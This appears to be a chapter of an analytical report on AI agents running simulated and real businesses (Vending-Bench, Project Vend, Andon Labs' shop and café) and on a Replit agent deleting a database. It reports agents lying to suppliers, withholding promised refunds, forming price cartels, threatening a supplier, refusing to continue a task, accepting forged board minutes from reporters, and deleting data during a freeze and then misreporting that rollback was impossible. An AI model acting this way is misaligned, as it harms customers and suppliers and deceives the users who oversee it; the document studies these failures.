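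Context is harder to assess, because both benchmarks provide it. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the briefs to 42% of their original length on average, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out what information it needed. No experts worked from the same short briefs, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have done better. A new employee might have struggled too, but can ask a colleague for the missing information.

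The false picture of the bathroom is a better candidate for a failure to understand the client's purpose. The client wanted to see a particular design, and a picture that doesn't show it doesn't help, however good it looks. But an agent that understood this could have produced the same picture because it couldn't make a proper one. As with agents that cheat on tests, we can't tell from the finished work which explanation is right.

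Purpose matters more in research, because a well-run experiment can still fail to answer the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions whose answers nobody had yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors, who had asked the questions, rejected both results. Being able to build and run the experiments wasn't enough to satisfy them, though two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

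### Work that colleagues pass on

In an ordinary office, nobody compares AI-generated work with a professional's version before sending it to a colleague. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) popularised the term "workslop" in the *Harvard Business Review* for AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't move the task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month. These employees estimated that dealing with each case took nearly two hours.

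The survey came from BetterUp and a laboratory at Stanford University. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it has a commercial interest in problems that better management might solve. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether a document came from AI, and people may be quick to suspect this when a document is bad. There is no matching figure for useless work that colleagues produced without AI, which was already common in offices before 2023. The results are good evidence that many employees feel burdened by such work, but weak evidence of how much of it there is or what it costs.

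They also can't show how much the model was at fault. The sender may have typed one vague line and forwarded the output without reading it closely. Unlike the model, the sender usually knew who would read the report and what decision depended on it, and could have checked whether the report would help.

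## Simulated businesses run for a year

An agent that runs a business has to deal with the results of its own decisions, which someone who forwards a useless report rarely does. If the agent forgets to order stock today, it has nothing to sell next week. Simulating the business lets researchers study how an agent's decisions affect it over months without risking real money.

Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI agents run businesses. Their benchmark, *Vending-Bench* (2025), has agents run a simulated vending machine, which involves ordering snacks, stocking the machine, setting prices and collecting the cash. Each task is easy, so the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can keep doing them all correctly for a long time.

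### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It searches the internet for products and wholesalers, then orders by email, and GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about each company. The goods reach a storage room a few days later. A second agent, which stands in for a human worker or a robot, moves the goods to the machine, sets prices and collects cash on the main agent's instructions. Each tool use takes 5 minutes to 5 hours of simulated time. The main agent can also skip to the next morning, when it receives a report of what has sold.

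GPT-4o gives every product a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity ε, the percentage by which sales change when the price rises by 1%. Sales are then roughly

normal sales × (1 + ε × (price − reference price) / reference price) × adjustments,

where the adjustments cover the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products in the machine. Suppose that a soda normally sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.40, the price is 20% higher, so sales fall by 30% to 7 cans and revenue falls from $20 to $16.80.

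The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes and look them up later. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is the sum of its cash, the cash still in the machine, and the unsold stock at wholesale prices. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times.

### Collapses over a late delivery

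Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,218, but it sold nothing in its worst run. Most collapses began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the expected delivery date given in a supplier's email, although the goods might not arrive until later that day. When the second agent reported that the goods weren't there, a person would have checked again in the afternoon.

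In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided instead that the system had failed. It also misread the rule about the fee, thinking the business would fail after ten days without sales. It wrote to executives who didn't exist and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. The software kept prompting it to carry on, but the model kept replying that there was no business to run and once called the business "metaphysically impossible".

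Other models made the same kind of mistake but reacted differently. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions in ordinary sentences instead of using the required format, and so did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storage room once, before an order had arrived, and accused the supplier of keeping its money. Its emails grew more threatening until it gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. The goods had been in storage for most of that time. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered hundreds of messages later, when it noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine.

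All these agents had a tool that would have revealed their mistake, but they assumed their first explanation was right and acted on it. Their later behaviour would often have been fairly logical if that explanation had been true.

The FBI run also reveals a flaw in the scoring. Time passes only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that refuses to act stops paying the fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest score, apparently from this run, was $476. That is higher than GPT-4o's average of $335, even though GPT-4o sold 258 items per run.

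### Memory and the human comparison

Backlund and Petersson tested whether the collapses happened because the agents' context windows had filled up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day its 30,000-token window filled and the average day its sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. The correlation between the two dates was only 0.167, and the researchers concluded that longer inputs couldn't be the whole explanation.

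But that correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling after 25 days and took 111 days to fill its window. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. A correlation across nine averages can't settle whether full windows cause collapses, partly because old messages drop out once the window is full, so an agent that fails weeks later may have lost information it needed. The records of individual runs are better evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually failed before it could have lost any messages, and the typical first mistake was to misinterpret a recent email.

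The human comparison rests on even less evidence, a single five-hour run in which one person finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini both averaged more, but the person's run covered only 67 days. Up to the point where sales stopped, the person gained (844 − 500) / 67 ≈ $5.10 a day, compared with about $16.80 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $4.70 for o3-mini. The participant thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played, which is plausible, but one run can't confirm it.

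### A harder year and higher scores

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* adds problems that the company met while running real vending machines. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or change the terms of a deal, deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent gets better tools for notes and reminders, and *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent's context is limited to 69,000 tokens. Every run now lasts a year unless the agent goes bankrupt. The score is the bank balance on the last day, so unsold stock is not counted.

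Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The table compares this estimate with the average balances of agents that had no competitors at their location. The figures for GPT-6 Sol and several other recent models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model, playing alone | Final balance | Share of $63,000 |
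|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $1,473 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 17.7% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 24.6% |

Excluding the starting $500, GPT-6 Astra made about $41 a day, while the human strategy would make an estimated $171. The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, matching the human strategy's $63,000 would take (63,000 − 15,515) / 822 ≈ 58 months, though a few strong releases could easily shorten this. The $63,000 is estimated rather than taken from an actual run.

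Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Claude Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422. The margins of error for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlap, so either could earn more on average.

GPT-5.1 did badly because it trusted its suppliers too much. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the model paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then found that the company had gone out of business. It also bought soda at $2.40 a can. The best models find good prices and keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, unlike in 2025, when every model's sales eventually stopped on average.

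A high balance is therefore good evidence that an agent stayed coherent, since a collapse in the spring would leave it with little money in December, but it doesn't show which skills the agent used. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer simulation of vending businesses, points out that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. The balance also doesn't reflect any harm that has no effect on the agent's income or costs in the simulation. Andon Labs lists price, season, weather and the day of the week among the things that affect sales, but not the machine's reputation, so an agent that cheats a customer may lose no sales the next day.

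### Unpaid refunds and invented quotes

Agents cheated customers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed to refund a customer for an expired Snickers bar and then didn't pay, reasoning that "every dollar matters". In its review of the year, the model listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies and credited this with saving hundreds of dollars. According to Claude World, it also got a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", when it was also buying from competitors.

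Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. Claude Opus 5.5 lied by this standard. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower prices. In another, its supplier refused its request to cut the price of a soda from $1.35 to $1.00. Claude then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for.

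The false quotes are bad behaviour, but they are also evidence of foresight, because Claude Opus 5.5 predicted how a supplier would react to a quote and chose the figure accordingly. The agents of early 2025, by contrast, couldn't reliably tell whether an order had arrived.

### When the agents compete

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but each has its own score. The balances depend on who else is competing, so they aren't comparable with the solo results or between rounds. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200, according to TechFeed. In September, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Claude Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly gives Claude Opus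 5's solo balance of about $11,182 as its result against the other agents.)

The agents misbehaved in new ways when they competed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 arranged with rivals to sell water at $3, and it raised its Kit Kat price by 75% when another machine ran out. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, it also broke 11 truces, while the GPT model broke two and Kimi broke one. It identified price-fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. It paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games.

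Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. It still lied to suppliers and refused refunds, so a model that improves in one respect may not improve in others.

### Better behaviour and lower earnings

Claude Opus 4.8 was an earlier exception. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it showed none of the deception found in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and did less price-fixing, but it also earned much less. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Claude Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty.

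Andon Labs suspects that the model reasoned too much. At the highest reasoning effort, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Claude Opus 4.7. The software therefore had to compress the history more than twice as often, and details may have been lost each time. The model also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept overlapping notes with names such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". At a lower effort it did much better, though still worse than Claude Opus 4.7. This result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, since lowering the effort affects more than the number of compressions. The result also suggests that memory may matter more than the correlation in the original study implied.

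The other models' results don't suggest that honesty lowers profits. GPT-6 Astra has the highest solo balance, and Andon Labs says that it never lied. Claude Fable 5 lied and formed cartels, yet it earned less than Claude Opus 4.7 at every level of effort. Claude Opus 4.8's losses to fraudsters and its empty machine explain its poor result more simply than its better behavior does.

Its better behavior may not have come from better values, either. When it declined to cheat, the reason usually seemed to be the risk of getting caught. In one case it wrote that collusion was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons.

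### A misunderstood purpose or a game played to win

In the 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the instructions told the agent to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". The published prompt for Vending-Bench 2 adds that only the balance counts. On this reading, the agents understood the task. Deception was part of the game, as bluffing is in poker, and no real customer was waiting for a refund. Some models reasoned this way. Claude Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway", and Claude Opus 4.8 noted that the simulation allowed rivals to coordinate prices.

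On the opposite view, the instruction should be read as a business owner would mean it. A shop manager told to do whatever it takes to raise profits will work late and haggle, but wouldn't normally take this as permission to break the law. The prompt describes a job at a company, and the company would be held responsible for a cartel. Other models with the same kind of goal behaved differently. In the games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude, and it finished ahead of Claude Fable 5.

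Claude Fable 5's own reasoning doesn't fully fit either view. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", which suggests it didn't see price-fixing as an allowed move in a game, but later in the same run it considered a price agreement that would leave it "plausible deniability". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it, so it didn't treat everything as permitted. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what does the most harm. In a separate set of business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

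Ignorance is a poor explanation for these cases, as it was for models that cheated on tests, because the agents could name the rule and often predict who would object. But the instructions reward only the balance, so the simulation can't show whether the agents would act the same way for an owner who cared about the law and about keeping customers. Researchers could test this by adding these concerns to the prompt and checking whether the same models stop lying.

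## Real shops run by agents

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the vending business from simulation to a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month, an agent nicknamed Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran the shop, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with its customers, Anthropic employees, on Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, acted as its wholesaler.

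Anthropic's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told Claudius to generate profits and said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius lost money even though it had been given this goal explicitly.

### Sales below cost

One customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Then an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, which started a trend for metal cubes. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It bought a lot of them and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the value of the business. It also charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and it didn't change its plans when a customer pointed this out.

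Employees also persuaded Claudius to offer discount codes, and it gave some items away. It offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who made up nearly all its customers. If it bought a snack for $8 and listed it at $10, the discount would lower the price to $7.50, and the shop would lose 50 cents on almost every sale. When an employee questioned the discount on these grounds, Claudius called it an excellent point. It later announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

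Claudius stated the problem and proposed a remedy, but later didn't act on either. Similarly, Gemma 2 27B calculated the values correctly in the bandit game but pressed the wrong button. Unlike Gemma, Claudius had days between its conclusion and its action, so it might have forgotten the decision.

It also got more basic facts wrong. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. On 31 March it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When an employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It recovered after it noticed that the date was April Fool's Day and invented a meeting in which security staff explained that it had all been a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

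Anthropic speculates that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests. It also blames missing tools, poor memory and loose instructions, and thinks that fixing these would prevent many of the failures. Anthropic makes Claude, so it has an interest in this optimistic view, but it later put the view to the test.

### Newer models, checklists and an AI manager

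Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers phase two, in which Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. The shop expanded to New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare and the business began to make money, although it still couldn't reliably profit from even its most popular items.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the better models, because many other things also changed. Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. Its inventory now showed what it had paid for each item. A second agent, Clothius, took over custom clothing and other merchandise, much of which sold at a decent profit. Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up throughout, and it doesn't report testing the old model with the new tools or the new models with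 the old tools.

Some of the changes have a fairly obvious effect, though. An agent that sees the purchase price beside each item is less likely to sell at a loss by accident, whichever model it runs on. Anthropic counts the new procedures among the most effective changes. Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time of a requested product before answering, where previously it had quoted a low price and an optimistic date straight away. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up, but they were more realistic. The procedure made Claudius look up the information it needed, much as pressing every button once at the start had helped Gemma. Some of the improvement came instead from the employees, who were getting tired of asking for deals.

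The AI manager, called Seymour Cash, helped less. It set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it and ask it to approve financial decisions. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The shop loses part of the price on a discount and all of it on a refund, so the two changes could easily cancel out, as in this imaginary month of sales at $20 each.

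| | Before the manager | After the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 25% discounts | 100, costing $500 | 20, costing $100 |
| Full refunds | 10, costing $200 | 30, costing $600 |
| Total given up | $700 | $700 |

Discounts fell under the manager, Cash, but it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suggests that the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. In one motivational message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

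The newer models were still easy to mislead. An engineer asked whether the shop would fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions in January. Cash proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, under which the engineer would buy the onions himself and the two sides would settle the difference between that price and the January price. If onions rose to $0.80, the shop would owe 400 × $0.15 = $60, and if they fell to $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop the same amount. The shop charged nothing for taking this risk, so it could expect no profit on average. The plan was also illegal, because a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Cash dropped it when another employee mentioned the law, but neither agent had asked how the contract would make money.

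### Forged papers in a newsroom

Anthropic employees had by then spent months trying to fool Claudius, so the company gave the set-ups from both phases to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the giveaways included a PlayStation 5.

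Fooling the version with a manager took a more elaborate trick. A reporter showed Claudius a document that supposedly proved the company's mission was to bring fun and joy to the newsroom. She added forged board minutes in which the directors suspended the manager's powers and all for-profit sales.

Claudius's mistake here was to accept the documents without checking them with someone who had authority over the shop. This failure differed from the sales below cost, because if the board of a real company decided to stop making a profit, its manager would be wrong to keep pursuing one. Claudius had also accepted a claim without checking it at Anthropic, where an employee convinced it, with no evidence, that his whole department had voted for a particular name for the manager. Claudius then confused naming the manager with electing one, and announced that a member of staff called Mihir was the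 new chief executive.

The people in the newsroom trial were trying to make the agent fail, so the trial is weak evidence of how much money Claudius would have lost in an ordinary office. But it shows that a shop run by an agent can make money from honest customers and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised when people try to cheat it.

### Andon Market

On 10 April 2026, Andon Labs opened a boutique on Union Street in San Francisco, managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna had to open a shop and make a profit. It chose the goods, prices and opening hours, and hired people to do the physical work.

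Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day, SFist (2026) reported. Later mistakes in the rota closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), which relays a report in the *New York Times*. Luna kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom, and these ended up on sale in the shop. None of the goods had price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna the price of a $28 mug or a $10 bar of soap.

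Luna had some idea of what the business needed. It told reporters that it could turn a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna also calculated that the shop had to make about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which put the shop's early losses at about $13,000.

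The rent is $7,500 a month, or $250 a day, and one clerk working eight hours at $23 an hour costs another $184. That leaves $66 of the $500 for the goods and the agent's tokens. Luna's figure is reasonable if it means profit on the goods, but much too low if it means sales. If the goods cost half their selling price, the shop would have to sell about $870 of them a day to cover just the rent and one clerk.

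It apparently fell far short of that. When a reporter from SFGate, a local news site, visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September, the shop was empty and the balance was $60,000. Revenue was far less than the cost of the agent's tokens. The reporter tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, and Luna replied that it didn't sell lollipops.

The real loss was probably more than $40,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and two full-time workers would have earned roughly $40,000 over the same period. If sales didn't even cover the cost of tokens, they can't have covered rent or wages, so the displayed balance must leave out some costs.

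### The employee who came late

In August, Luna dismissed a worker for the first time. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had only given the worker repeated warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

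Some of the delay may have been kindness. But an employee who is late three times out of four defeats the purpose of opening hours, and Luna had enough information to infer this without a handbook. Luna could also be firm. When the same employee announced another trip to the shops, Luna ordered them to stop because nobody else was there to watch the store, according to Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. Once the employee had gone, Luna recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview, an odd choice for a shop that had just lost sales through lateness.

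Luna's staff had fewer complaints. One clerk called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. He also said it was almost as if he ran the store while an AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignored instructions to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the sales floor. Luna's performance therefore partly reflects his good judgement.

### Andon Café

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Human baristas made the coffee. By May, Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its budget of about $21,000 and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink (Associated Press figures, cited in Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). The company hoped the high spending was mainly for setting up.

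In the early coverage, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared in the same week as Landymore's article, which described Mona as driving the café out of business. Sales were then more than $200 a day, but many of the visitors came out of curiosity. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November most days brought fewer than 10 purchases, and that on many days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. Ten customers would each have to spend over $20 to match spring sales, so setup costs can't explain all of the losses.

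Mona's purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a handful of employees. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them, and Mona's purchases became a local attraction.

During the first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of what followed. When the staff said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The suggestion was partly reasonable, since such ovens can cook eggs out of their shells. But Mona had responded to the lack of a stove without working out what would happen to an egg heated in its shell.

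### Canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches

The café also had trouble with fresh tomatoes spoiling before the baristas could use them, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches.

Canned tomatoes keep for years, so the order solved the spoilage problem. But the café cared about spoilage only because it needed tomatoes for sandwiches, and canned ones are too soft and wet for that. A replacement has to do the job of the thing it replaces. People wouldn't normally tell a buyer this, because it is obvious to anyone who pictures the sandwich.

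Mona could have ordered fewer fresh tomatoes more often, or taken tomato off the menu. Either would have prevented spoilage less thoroughly but been better for the café. An agent that judges a plan only by whether it removes the stated problem will prefer canned tomatoes.

The amount suggests that Mona didn't picture the sandwiches at all. At 50 grams per sandwich, 22.5 kilograms would fill 450. The mistake matters less for cans than for eggs, since cans don't go off, but it ties up money in stock the café can't use.

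The mistake has the same structure as the car wash question. A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, and spoilage is usually a good reason to buy cans, but neither reason holds here because of what the person wants to do next. We could test whether Mona takes this into account by asking it to order tomatoes once for soup and once for sandwiches. An agent that understands the purpose should buy cans for the soup and fresh tomatoes for the sandwiches. A single bad order doesn't show whether Mona would make this distinction if asked directly. It may well know that canned tomatoes make a poor sandwich, in which case this was an elicitation failure.

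### Permits, hiring and suppliers

The same agents did some difficult things well. Mona arranged electricity and internet for the café, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakery wholesalers. It advertised for baristas, interviewed them by phone and chose whom to hire. One barista it hired, Kajetan Grzelczak, kept the display of useless purchases but told reporters that Mona was a surprisingly good boss, communicative and open to his ideas for the menu, according to Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*. Luna found painters and other contractors online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. It also interviewed job candidates, though it didn't always mention that it was an AI. Claudius was good at finding suppliers from the start and quickly found two for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk.

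Unlike the daily orders, these tasks come with instructions and a clear way to tell whether they succeeded. A permit application has a form and a list of requirements, and an official eventually approves or rejects it. It is easy to check whether an internet connection works. Many people have also written down how to do such things. For the daily orders, the agent can't look up how many tomatoes this café will use by Thursday, and nobody rejects a bad order before the delivery arrives. The agents seem to do better when somebody else has already turned the goal into a list of steps with a clear end, which would also explain why checklists helped Claudius.

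An agent that could do only the set-up work would still be useful, because a new owner in a foreign city might spend weeks on it. But in San Francisco the company itself signed the lease and got the permits, so Luna did less to open the shop than some headlines suggested.

### Memory, agreeableness and missing senses

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blames Mona's strange purchases on its limited context window. When the record of an old order drops out, she says, the agent completely forgets placing it. This would explain why an agent buys more of something it already has, and perhaps Luna's candles too. It would also explain some mistakes unrelated to buying. Roya News' *Widespread Debate After AI-Run Café Opens in Sweden* reports that Mona missed requests for leave. Luna forgot its attendance policy and applied it again as soon as it found it.

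But forgetting doesn't explain the tomatoes well, because Mona ordered them in response to a problem it was dealing with at the time, and the sandwiches were part of that problem. Forgetting doesn't explain the eggs well either. They arrived in the first week, when there was little to forget, though Mona might never have had a list of the kitchen equipment. Luna had lost its policy but kept issuing warnings, so it hadn't lost track of the lateness. Putting a current list of stock, equipment and open orders into every prompt would test the explanation. If Mona then stopped buying gloves but kept buying cans, forgetting would explain only the gloves.

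If Anthropic is right that the cause is trained agreeableness, the agent should instead make mistakes when people want something from it, and those mistakes should give people what they want. The discounts, the free cubes and the refunds all fit this pattern. So does the way Claudius agreed to abolish discounts when one employee criticised them, then brought them back when others asked. Forgetting could also explain this reversal, but not why nearly all the mistakes with customers favoured the customer.

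Agreeableness doesn't explain all of these mistakes, though. Nobody asked Mona for 3,000 gloves. The customer who wanted Irn-Bru offered more than six times its price, and an agent that was simply eager to please would have ordered it at once. Missing the $85 profit looks more like inattention to the goal. Language models aren't always agreeable either, since Claude Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds in the Vending-Bench simulation.

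The agents also can't see, hear or walk around the way a shopkeeper can. In photographs of the shop floor, Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. Some of the shirts it ordered were misprinted, with its smiling logo reduced to a circle, and they went on sale anyway. A person in the room would have noticed both mistakes, and a buyer who had stood in the café's kitchen would have known that it had no stove.

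Yet the agents made mistakes even when someone told them what they couldn't see. Claudius had received a message about the free Coke Zero, and Mona had received one about the stove. Missing senses explain why an agent lacks a fact, but not why it uses the fact poorly once told. Missing senses may also explain some of what looks like agreeableness. Claudius learned most of what it knew about its surroundings from the same people who wanted free snacks. A human manager who doubted them could walk down the corridor and ask, but Claudius had almost no other source of information.

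### Why the losses are hard to interpret

None of these businesses was compared with a similar one run by a person, so the $40,000 shouldn't be treated as the cost of replacing a human manager with an agent. New boutiques and cafés often lose money. A human manager probably wouldn't have lost money on toilet-seat covers, but might still have lost some with the same lease. Luna's founders said before the shop opened that they didn't expect it to make much money.

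We can't use the shops to rank the models either. Claude ran a boutique in San Francisco and Gemini opened a café in Stockholm, so any difference between their results might come from the trade, the rent or the neighbourhood. The earlier vending machines offer little more evidence. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines, six models and over 500 users, with total sales of just over $14,000. That is about $2,000 per machine, so a surge in demand for one product, such as metal cubes, could noticeably change a machine's total.

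Publicity affects the results in both directions. Some customers come to buy because an AI runs the shop, and others come to look, to write an article or to trick the agent. The staff also know that they are part of an experiment. Fortune (2026) notes that Luna's workers are formally employed by Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, so they don't depend on the shop's success as the staff of a small business would. The guaranteed pay protects them from the agent's mistakes but also removes a reason to correct those mistakes before they cost money.

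It isn't always clear who made a decision, either. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, claims that Luna makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input and consults its "Board" when it meets an obstacle. But the SFGate reporter concluded that people still had to approve everything. Neither description fits the dismissal very well, since Luna recommended it, but only after people had told it where to look.

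Andon Labs has a commercial interest in the answer. In September it announced Pion, a platform for handing a business over to agents, which it says will allow many more experiments than it could run itself. Several shops of the same kind, some run by agents and some by people with the same budget, would provide better evidence than another famous shop. Until somebody runs that comparison, the agents' individual decisions are better evidence than the balance sheets, because a person could also have lost $40,000 on Union Street, but few people would buy canned tomatoes for a fresh sandwich.

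## Harmful and irreversible actions in deployment

The café lost a little money on canned tomatoes. Other agents, doing ordinary work rather than a test, have deleted data that their users needed. In the best-documented cases, we know roughly what the user asked for, what the agent did and what it wrote afterwards.

### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds programs from descriptions in plain language. He had declared a "code and action freeze", so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his approval. Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day of the trial he discovered the agent had deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

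The agent could have avoided the deletion without foreseeing its consequences, because the freeze already prohibited it. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted running unauthorised commands and wrote, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part." It said it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, but an empty result during a freeze is a reason to stop and report the problem.

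The agent also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version of a project, wouldn't work in this case, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation describes rollback as undoing database changes too, so the agent could have checked. The false claim might have done more harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed.

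### An inbox and a lost instruction

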